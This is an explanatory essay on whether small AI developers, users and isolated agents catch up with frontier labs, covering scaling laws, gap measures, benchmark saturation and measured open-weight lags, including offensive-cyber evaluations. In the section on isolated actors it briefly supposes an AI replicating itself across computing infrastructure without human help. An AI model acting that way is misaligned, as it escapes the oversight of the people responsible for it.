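# Do small AI actors catch up with large ones? Economies of scale, diffusion and growth

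## Who is being compared, and the terms needed

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as the *frontier*, and spend more on it every year. Small actors have far fewer resources. They include start-ups and university groups that train their own models, ordinary users who rent or download models trained by others, and, in some scenarios, AI agents that run with no organisation behind them. All of these small actors can do more than they could a few years ago, but the frontier has also advanced, so they may not be catching up.

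Researchers disagree about whether small AI actors catch up with large ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer on a small, constant budget will eventually build models that come close to the best. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, conclude that the biggest spenders keep their advantage even as capabilities spread, unless performance has a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with about a tenth of a leader's computing power can probably make up part of the handicap but not all of it. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because "small" means something different in each paper.

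A good deal of policy depends on whether small actors catch up. If they do, many actors will have capabilities that make misuse easier, and rules aimed at a few large companies will become less effective. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray calls the time before that happens a "governance window" for stronger safety standards. If small actors do not catch up, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, expect a few wealthy firms or states to control capabilities that nobody else can get, and expect restrictions on chip exports to hold a rival back durably instead of only delaying it.

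### Why falling costs do not settle it

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, for about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), can now train a model that scores higher on the same set of tests for about $73, in three hours, on one machine with eight chips. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Training costs for image recognition also fell earlier. Pilz and colleagues report that a classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

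Such numbers compare a small actor today with a large one in the past, so they don't measure whether small actors are gaining on large ones. OpenAI can also use cheaper chips and better methods. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of these improvements. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance each year, which benefits everyone, including whoever was ahead.

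The leaders have also raised their spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, from data for 2010 to 2022, that investment in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a budget of $43,000 would grow to roughly $320 million after seven years. Karpathy's $73 therefore doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed, stayed the same or widened since 2019.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of what drives model performance, reports both movements. The computing power needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, while the share of frontier performance that computing power explains rose from 77% to 88%. So anyone who claims that small actors are catching up needs the rates of progress of both small and large actors, measured over the same period.

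### Compute and what it buys

*Compute*, short for computational resources, means the chips, software and data centres on which AI runs. Researchers often count it in floating point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a program performs. Developers use compute for *training*, in which a model learns from data, and then for *inference*, in which the finished model produces answers. Training is a one-time cost for each model, while inference costs money with every use. Spending more on inference can also improve the answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that models do much better on hard problems in mathematics and programming when they work through intermediate steps before replying. A rich organisation can therefore outspend a poor one both on training a model and on running it for longer on each problem.

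A *scaling law* is a regular relationship between the resources that go into a model and the performance that comes out. Gundlach and colleagues use this one:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute in FLOP. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. They assume that a dollar buys about 10^17 FLOP, so $1,000 buys 10^20 and gives a loss of 2.55. Spending $10,000 lowers the loss to 2.29, and spending $100,000 lowers it to 2.12. The first tenfold increase costs an extra $9,000 and takes 0.26 off the loss, while the next costs an extra $90,000 and takes off 0.18. Performance improves predictably with compute, but at a diminishing rate. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve a model's error rate.

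Much of the dispute over catching up depends on how much a small difference in loss matters to someone using the model, which is a harder question.

*Effective compute* is the computing power a developer uses multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and that better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. A developer who never spends more than $1,000 therefore has 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. A frontier developer also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. These figures assume that all developers benefit equally from progress in hardware and algorithms. That assumption favors the small developer, because, as Epoch AI notes, some innovations, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models,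 save more compute in larger training runs.

Small actors can also use what large ones have already made. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model whose developer publishes its weights is an *open-weight model*. Anyone may download and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", whose weights need not be published. In the original, strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output, which outsiders usually cannot see. People now often use the term more loosely for training on the text that a stronger model produces, which any paying customer can collect.

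The last term, *time horizon*, is a measure of a model's ability. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Evaluators take tasks of many lengths, find out how long each takes a person, fit a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is one half. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 on software tasks, a figure that later models have passed. This means that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long, not that it ran for that long itself.

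### Four kinds of small actor

The *fixed-budget developer* trains models and spends the same amount every year while the frontier spends more. The standard example is the hypothetical developer with $1,000 in Gundlach and colleagues; Karpathy's $73 run is a similar real example. The large organisation in this comparison is just a spending curve. It starts from the same $1,000 in 2017, when Gundlach and colleagues reckon that sum could pay for a leading model, and then follows the largest training runs upward. The ratio between the two budgets therefore grows without limit, and any catching up has to come from diminishing returns.

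A *compute-poor developer* is much larger, with roughly a tenth of a frontier company's compute and spending that also grows. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI are examples. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. "Large" here means a particular rival with its whole compute budget, most of which goes to experiments rather than final training runs. If both sides' spending grows at the same rate, the ratio stays at ten, and a technique that helps both equally doesn't change it. To close the gap, a compute-poor company needs advantages that its rival does not share, or faster growth in its own compute.

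Most people belong to neither group, because they never train a model. The *small user* rents a model or downloads one, as Willison does when he runs Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, on his laptop. This user is naturally compared with a customer who can pay for the best model on the market. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can afford one cent per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By their cautious estimate, that user can run a model nine times larger every year. At some point the user can afford the best model available, and the gap in quality for a single query closes. A gap in quantity may remain, since a large company can run the same model on a million tasks at once.

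Small users depend on developers' decisions to publish their models. Open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by a short interval, often less than a year, but many of them come from compute-poor developers who may stop publishing. Epoch AI points out that Alibaba, which makes Qwen, already keeps its best models closed. If others did the same, users who rely on downloads would fall behind, even though the developers themselves had lost no ground. A capable model running on a laptop is also poor evidence about what anyone can *train* on a laptop owner's budget, because a company with a great many chips trained it.

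An *isolated actor* is a project or agent that does not trade, share knowledge or receive new models from others. One example would be a secret programme that relies only on its own discoveries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself, spreads across computing infrastructure and adapts to obstacles without human help. Such a system would be another example if it then improved itself using only what it already had. The isolated actor is compared with the rest of the world, including all the laboratories, chip makers and customers that still deal with one another. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether such a project could outpace everyone else.

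An isolated actor loses the 3.9-fold yearly gain that the fixed-budget developer gets without spending more, because both the cheaper chips and the better algorithms come mostly from outside. It must produce any growth itself. An agent that sells its work, rents servers and downloads each new open-weight model economically resembles an unusual small user, not an isolated actor. People can easily confuse the two cases, for instance by citing the rapid progress of open-weight models as evidence of what an agent could do alone.

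### Three forces

A large actor has an economy of scale when its size makes each unit of its spending more productive. A commercial bakery that heats one big oven to bake five hundred loaves pays less per loaf than a household that heats a small oven to bake two. A company has an economy of scale if, for example, it can afford to test a new training method at full size and then apply the result to every later model. A company with ten times the money does not have one merely because it buys ten times as much.

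Diffusion, the spread of knowledge between actors, usually helps whoever is behind. AI researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers, and they gossip. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI describes "four minute mile" effects, where news of one laboratory's breakthrough prompts others to work hard to repeat it. But large companies also read the academic literature and hire from smaller rivals, so how much diffusion helps a small actor catch up depends on how much more it learns from the large one than it gives away.

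The shape of growth can matter even when nobody has an advantage in skill or information. Suppose two savings accounts, one with $100 and one with $1,000, both earn 5% a year. The larger account stays ten times the size of the smaller, and the smaller is always about 47 years behind, while the difference in dollars doubles about every 14 years. The ratio would grow if the bank paid a higher rate on larger balances and shrink if it paid a lower rate on them.

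## Choosing how to measure the gap

Whether the two savings accounts described above are moving apart depends on the measure. The difference in dollars keeps growing, while the ratio and the number of years between them stay the same. Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem, which is harder to notice because many AI tests have a maximum score.

### Difference, ratio and lag

Economists faced this problem when they compared richer and poorer groups. Sicherl's *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987) describes three ways to state a gap. The *difference* is one party's value minus the other's on a given date, and the *ratio* is one value divided by the other. The *lag*, or "time distance" in Sicherl's terms, is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. In one of Sicherl's examples, men earned 37% more than women in 1976. Men had earned the women's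 1976 wage, adjusted for inflation, in 1969, so the lag was seven years.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag*, Koenig imagines two countries. In 1970 Country A has 16 units of technological capability and Country B has 1. A's capability doubles every five years and B's every three and a third, so by 1990 they have 256 and 64. B has cut its lag from 20 years to 10 and the ratio from 16 to 4, but the difference has grown from 15 units to 192. On these trends the difference keeps growing until about 2005, and B catches up in 2010.

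Lag and ratio can also disagree, because a month's lag means more when the leader is moving fast. If the leader's ability doubles at a regular interval, then

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If the frontier's ability doubles every four months, a small developer four months behind has half the frontier's ability. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag leaves the developer with a quarter. So a developer could shorten its lag and still fall further behind in ability. For example, if its lag fell from six months to four while the frontier's doubling time fell from six months to two, it would go from half the frontier's ability to a quarter.

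The phrase "eight months behind" is also ambiguous. Suppose the frontier is four times as capable as a small developer, and its capability doubles every four months while the small developer's doubles every three. The frontier was at the small developer's current level eight months ago. The small developer will reach the frontier's *present* level in six months, but will need 24 months to catch up because the frontier will keep improving. Sicherl gives a separate formula for each measure. Someone who wants to know when today's best capabilities will spread needs the six-month figure, although the eight-month figure is easier to measure.

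The lag is convenient because it doesn't depend on the scale. If the frontier first reached some level on a test in March and a small developer did so in September, the lag is six months whether the examiner reports percentages, error rates or letter grades. For the same reason, a lag can't show how much the gap matters. Sicherl (2011), in a working paper for the OECD, recommends using it alongside the other measures rather than replacing them.

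Differences and ratios do depend on the scale, so a change of scale can turn a closing gap into a widening one.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson and colleagues work out when this happens. Their group includes the three researchers who originally argued that "meek" models on fixed budgets would catch up, and they now think the answer depends on the metric.

By a metric they mean a curve, P(C), that gives a model's performance for each amount C of effective training compute. The curve must be smooth, and it must never fall as compute rises, since a developer whose bigger model turned out worse could just keep the old one. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. Each year the small developer's effective compute grows by a factor a, and that of the frontier developer, whose budget also grows, by a larger factor b. After t years, the gap is

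P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

A metric is *meek* if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run for every starting point and every pair of growth factors with b > a > 1. Otherwise it is *mighty*. The gap on a mighty metric doesn't have to grow, and may instead settle at a constant nonzero size.

This definition uses the difference in performance and ignores the lag in time. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues assume, 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and about 14-fold for the frontier, the small developer takes almost twice as long to reach any given level. It reaches the frontier's year-five level about five years late and the year-ten level about ten years late. A small developer can therefore converge on a meek metric while its lag grows every year.

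**Bounded metrics.** Every metric with a ceiling is meek. Both developers keep climbing the same curve toward the same limit, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero. The frontier developer gets close to the limit sooner, but then has little room left to improve. The proof assumes that both developers are on the same curve. If the frontier developer had private data that raised its ceiling, the two would approach different limits and some of the gap would remain.

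**Unbounded metrics.** Some metrics without a ceiling are also meek, if they rise slowly enough. The boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to log C, but compute has to be squared to add the same amount to log log C. Going from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ FLOP adds 0.69 to log log C, and so does going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰.

Squaring matters because, in the long run, the frontier's compute is roughly the small developer's compute raised to a fixed power, log b / log a, which is about 1.9 at the rates above. The frontier therefore stays almost one squaring ahead. If each squaring adds the same amount to performance, the gap settles at a constant, about 0.66 on the log log C scale. The gap closes if the gain from each further squaring shrinks toward zero. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded metric is meek exactly when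 P(C) divided by log log C tends to zero.

The proof requires that the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually move in only one direction. This excludes a metric that rises in equal steps, with a longer flat stretch after each one. Such a metric could grow more slowly than log log C on average, but each time the frontier climbed a step, the small developer would be a whole step behind until it followed, so the gap would keep reopening.

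| How performance rises with compute | Gap in the long run | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Closes | Meek |
| Without limit, but more slowly than log log C | Closes | Meek |
| As log log C | Settles at a constant | Mighty |
| As log C | Widens by the same amount each year | Mighty |
| As a power of C | Widens exponentially | Mighty |

I doubt anyone could locate the log log C boundary in real data, because log log C rises only from 3.83 to 4.13 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Fortunately, most metrics people use either have a ceiling or rise at least as fast as log C.

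### One ability on two scales

Many bounded metrics have an unbounded twin that describes the same ability.

**Accuracy and nines.** Engineers often count reliability in nines: 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three. Suppose a model needs T tokens to answer a question and gets each token right with probability e^(−L), where L is the part of its loss that more compute can remove. If the tokens are independent, which is an idealisation, its accuracy is e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate is close to L × T. L falls as a power of compute, C, so the error rate does too, and the number of nines rises with log C. Accuracy is meek because it stops at 100%, while the number of nines is mighty because it has no limit.

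Suppose both developers start at 100,000 errors per million tasks, with the loss exponent and growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use. After 11 years, the small developer's model makes about 9,700 errors and the frontier's about 1,100. After 22 years, they make about 950 and 12. The gap in accuracy falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1, but the small developer goes from making nine times as many errors as the frontier to almost 80 times as many. A student who asks a few questions a day wouldn't notice the difference, but an insurer that processes a million claims probably would.

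**Win rate and playing strength.** The difference between two chess players' *Elo ratings* predicts the result of a game between them. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and that 400 extra points means ten times the strength. Fogelson and colleagues compare strength to lottery tickets. If one player holds 30 tickets and the other 10, the first should win 75% of the time.

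Suppose a chess program on a phone is rated 800 points above the human world champion, and one on a large server is rated 1,200 points above. The phone should score 99% against the champion and the server 99.9%, so anyone who only wants to beat humans has no reason to pay for the server. But if the two programs play each other, the server should score about 91%. A program's score against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, even though its strength can keep growing.

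*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with compute in Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ratings rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Improvement stopped once the best models played perfectly, which on the 9×9 board took less than three hours of training on a single graphics card. So the task may limit a rating that could in principle rise forever. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a developer that nobody could beat at 9×9 might still lose on a bigger board.

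Elo ratings don't require agents to play each other. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) counts the higher-scoring of two agents as the winner on single-player tasks. The resulting ratings fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Analysts can convert many ordinary test scores to Elo ratings in the same way, so whether a metric has a ceiling is often their choice.

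**Success rate and time horizon.** Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One cares about the success rate, which can't exceed 100%, because they check the agent's code every few hours and want it to be right each time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so they care about the time horizon, which has no obvious limit.

A simple model connects the two. If a task has n steps and an AI fails each one with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Its horizon, the longest task it completes half the time, is about 0.69/ε steps. With a 1% error rate per step, that is 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the horizon to 693 steps, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to 6,931. Success on the original 69-step task goes from 50% to 93% to 99.3%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times longer,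 but adds less and less to the success rate on the fixed task.

Fogelson and colleagues turn this into a stylised projection with data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The frontier and a fixed-budget developer start level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months and passes one hour in early 2025. The small developer follows the same path at about 0.55 times the speed, a fraction that comes from growth rates close to those above. METR found that a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, which fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Their published formulas give the following values:

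| | Spring 2027 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier's horizon | 11 hours | 1,300 hours | 150,000 hours |
| Small developer's horizon | 1.3 hours | 18 hours | 250 hours |
| Ratio | 8.5 | 73 | 620 |
| Lag | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 5.4 years |
| Success on one-hour tasks, frontier and small | 89% and 56% | 99.8% and 92.4% | over 99.9% and 99.1% |
| Difference in success | 33 points | 7 points | under 1 point |

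An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that small developers had caught up, while one who saw only the ratio would conclude that they were almost out of contention. The levels in the table are not forecasts, and METR has already measured horizons above the value for 2027. The evidence that horizons rise as a power of training compute is also fairly thin, since the analysis behind it estimated some horizons from benchmark scores. But the contrast between the rows depends only on two developers moving along the same exponential trend at different speeds.

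A metric can change class when the extra compute goes into inference instead of training. Jones found that giving a trained Hex model more computation per move raised its rating only up to a plateau, and Fogelson and colleagues report that time horizons also show sharply diminishing returns to inference compute. A small user who can't afford long runs may therefore lose little on any one task. Fogelson and colleagues leave open the economic question of how much a rich user gains by running far more tasks at once.

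### Matching the measure to the purpose

**Thresholds.** Some harms become possible once a model can reliably do a particular task, such as reproducing a software vulnerability or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. For these harms, it matters when small actors reach that level and how long after the frontier they do so. In the table, the small developer reaches an 18-hour horizon in spring 2031, 3.6 years after the frontier. If 18 hours were the dangerous level, the frontier's 1,300-hour horizon would not delay that date.

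The right measure here is the lag at the threshold. Pilz and colleagues treat this lag as the time governments and companies have to prepare. The frontier's lead above the threshold can still help with defence, for example if its models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

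**Open-ended value.** For some uses, more ability is always worth having. A company that can delegate a month-long project gets something that a company limited to one-hour tasks can't easily get by running more of those tasks. In such cases, the appropriate measure of the gap is the ratio or difference on an unbounded metric. Fogelson and colleagues single out AI systems' revenue as an especially important metric, partly because frontier companies can keep raising their spending only if customers pay for the results.

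Harm can be open-ended too. The rate at which a model misbehaves in a test can't go above 100%, but if each incident does more damage as models become more capable, the expected harm could keep rising even while that rate falls.

An unbounded metric is a poor choice if nobody has a use for the extra ability. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled application with a fixed list of commands. Its speech model could keep improving on rare words for years without making the product more useful. A small developer whose model can recognise the commands has caught up in every way its customers care about.

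**Contests.** In some settings only rank counts. A government may give a whole contract to whichever model scores highest, and a trading firm may profit from being slightly faster than everyone else. Even on a bounded metric, the frontier developer always keeps some advantage, however small, so it could win every such contest. The terms "meek" and "mighty" don't cover this case, because the reward depends on both developers' performance, not on one developer's compute.

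A small technical lead matters more when the contest can detect small differences, which trading does and a short procurement test doesn't. Suppose that a buyer tests two models on 100 questions, and that one model gets 99.9% of such questions right on average and the other 99.99%. If the buyer knew these rates, the better model would always win. But the two models tie on the test about 90% of the time, and if the buyer settles ties by tossing a coin, the better model wins only about 54% of contracts. Pilz and colleagues add that an early winner may keep its customers after losing its technical lead, because switching suppliers is costly.

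A single capability can need all of these measures. Whether a criminal group can break into an ordinary company's network depends mostly on reaching a threshold. The number of companies it can attack at once is open-ended, and getting past a defender who also uses AI is a contest. Anyone who says that small actors are "catching up in cyber" should specify which of these they mean.

### Gaps that widen before they close

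Meekness is a claim about the very long run. If two developers start level, then on any metric where the gap between them ends at zero, it must first rise and then fall. In the METR-based projection, the gap peaks later and higher on harder tasks. It peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025 on four-minute tasks, 34 points in autumn 2026 on one-hour tasks, and 47 points around the end of 2027 on four-hour tasks.

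On this model, small developers eventually catch up on tasks of every length, but at any time there is some length on which they are falling behind. For the same two developers on the same day, a new benchmark set at the limit of what frontier models can do will tend to show a large gap, and an old one will show a closing gap.

How long convergence takes depends heavily on which advances small developers benefit from without having to make them themselves. With the growth rates in the projection, the small developer needs about 12 years from March 2023 to reach 99% on one-hour tasks. If it benefited from cheaper hardware but from none of the frontier's better algorithms, it would need about 51 years. Fogelson and colleagues correctly point out that their result holds as long as some progress is shared, but a regulator deciding what to do this decade should care more about the difference between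 12 and 51 years than about what happens eventually.

The projection could also be too pessimistic about small developers, because it assumes that the frontier's spending grows exponentially throughout the comparison. If revenue stops justifying that growth, the gap in compute may itself start to shrink. If growth followed a power of time instead of an exponential, every metric would stay in the same class, but convergence would come later.

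### Convergence that is only a ceiling

The usual mistake is to conclude that small developers have caught up in general because scores have converged on a benchmark where the best models already score near the maximum.

Suppose a frontier model improves from 90% to 98% on a test while a small developer's model improves from 70% to 94%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 4, but the small developer's model made three times as many errors before (30% against 10%) and still does (6% against 2%). Comparing error rates takes a minute, and I would do it first with any claim that a gap has narrowed. The comparison can mislead if the test has faulty questions, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on them. If 1% of the questions have wrong answer keys, the real error rates in the example are closer to 5% and 1%, and the ratio is five.

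Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a more formal check. They call a benchmark *saturated* if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but well below that level, they call it *stagnated*, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. They measure how close the scores are with a saturation index, e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

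I would use the index to rank benchmarks, not to judge a single one. If the best model gets 95% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best gets 93%, the gap is about six times its ordinary standard error and clearly real. But Akhtar and colleagues deliberately replace the number of questions with its square root so that huge tests don't dominate. This makes R about 0.6 and the index 0.70, just inside their "high saturation" category. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The index doesn't test for a ceiling, so users have to check separately whether scores are near one. The ceiling may be well under 100% if the test rejects some correct answers.

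Their results also suggest that benchmarks with more questions allow a better comparison, because they were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. If the gap reappears on a larger or harder test of the same skill, the earlier convergence came from the first test's ceiling. The lag is another useful check, as long as frontier scores are still below the maximum. A small developer that is catching up should match the frontier's old scores after shorter and shorter delays.

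Small developers sometimes really do catch up on a task, because performance on the task itself can hardly improve any further. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a small developer that can do this has nothing left to catch up on in that task. This doesn't show that small developers have caught up in general.

Gaps can also narrow on a scale that has no ceiling. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied Elo ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gaps to the 20th and 50th fell by 61% and 66%. These gaps are differences in rating, which is the right way to compare Elo ratings. A ratio such as "95% of the leader's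 Elo" is meaningless because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the ratio without changing any prediction.

This is better evidence of convergence than bunched scores on an old test, but it doesn't show that small developers are gaining. The model in tenth place may belong to a very large company. More competitors can also bring tenth place closer to first without any of them catching up, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold over the period. There could also be a hidden ceiling, as there was in Hex. If most visitors ask questions that many models now answer well, their votes will split more evenly, even if the leader is far ahead on work that few visitors bring.

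## Measuring the gap as it stands

Most published measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with *closed* models, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. Analysts usually express the gap as a lag. In 2026, many have put the leading open-weight models two to seven months behind, though estimates are higher on some tests. The estimates vary partly because analysts tested different things and calculated the lag in different ways.

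### Calculating a lag

The basic way to measure the gap is to count the days between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on a given index.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare old and new models on a common scale. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

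By 3 December, the same model was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without an open-weight model beating Kimi's score. The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so an open-weight model is closest to the frontier on the day of its release.

This can make two studies seem to disagree when both are right. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 120 days, and each one is 64 days behind on release. The lag grows from 64 days to 184 before the next release resets it, and it averages 124. An analyst who measures the lag only on release days will report about two months, while one who averages it over every day will report about four.

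Lags also change abruptly because closed models improve in jumps. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which scored 323. That is only 14 points below Kimi, but the first closed model to reach 323 was Claude Fable 5, released in June, so Ergo was 175 days behind on release. A difference of a few points can change which closed model counts as the match, and so move the lag by weeks or months.

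### Epoch AI's general index

Epoch AI reduces these problems by averaging over time and allowing for uncertainty in the scores. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

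"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

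For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on release, because the frontier had passed its score by November. But these scores are uncertain by several points. Under the generous rule, the two models count as level if Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in one sample out of 20, and the lag then runs only from the release of a clearly better model.

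The difference in scores provides a rough check on the lag in months. Over the same five months, open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI has also found that frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and the interval runs from six months to a little over nine. Seven months is closer to the strict figure than to the headline figure of four, so four months is probably at the low end of what Epoch AI's data support.

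The lag doesn't seem to have fallen recently on this index. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase is small and comes from comparing a five-month period with one of almost three years, so it's weak evidence that the gap is widening, but better evidence that it isn't narrowing rapidly.

### Cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of the gap in offensive cybersecurity. The paper uses two types of test, which give different estimates.

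The *narrow tasks* are 70 problems in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight need an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

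The *cyber ranges* are simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model even at its release.

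AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If it loses track of the plan, it would probably also struggle with long tasks unrelated to hacking.

AISI concludes that the cyber gap has narrowed, since its earlier internal tests had put open-weight models from January to September 2025 six to ten months behind. However, the lag for GLM-5.2 is measured against models from February 2026. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that two later closed models,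 GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost completed the cyber range on which GLM-5.2 stalled.

Later tests suggest that open-weight developers have found the April jumps hard to match. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In August the two institutes tested a newer model, Kimi K3, on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

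Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, has the most recent cyber estimate. On 16 October 2026, it put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI used a different set of tests. GLM-5.3 had also been out since at least August, so a lag measured from mid-October would include at least eight weeks without a better open-weight model.

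### Mozilla's two reports

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a report on open-weight AI in July 2026 and updated it in September. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. In its July announcement, Mozilla said that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and that the performance gap was just 3%.

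That figure is an average difference in benchmark scores, 3.3 percentage points according to Business Standard. An average can hide a large gap on the hardest tests, especially if scores on the easier ones are near their ceiling. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the most demanding test of AI agents that Mozilla included, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open-weight model scored 67.9% (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). The open-weight model failed almost twice as often, at 32.1% against 16.6%.

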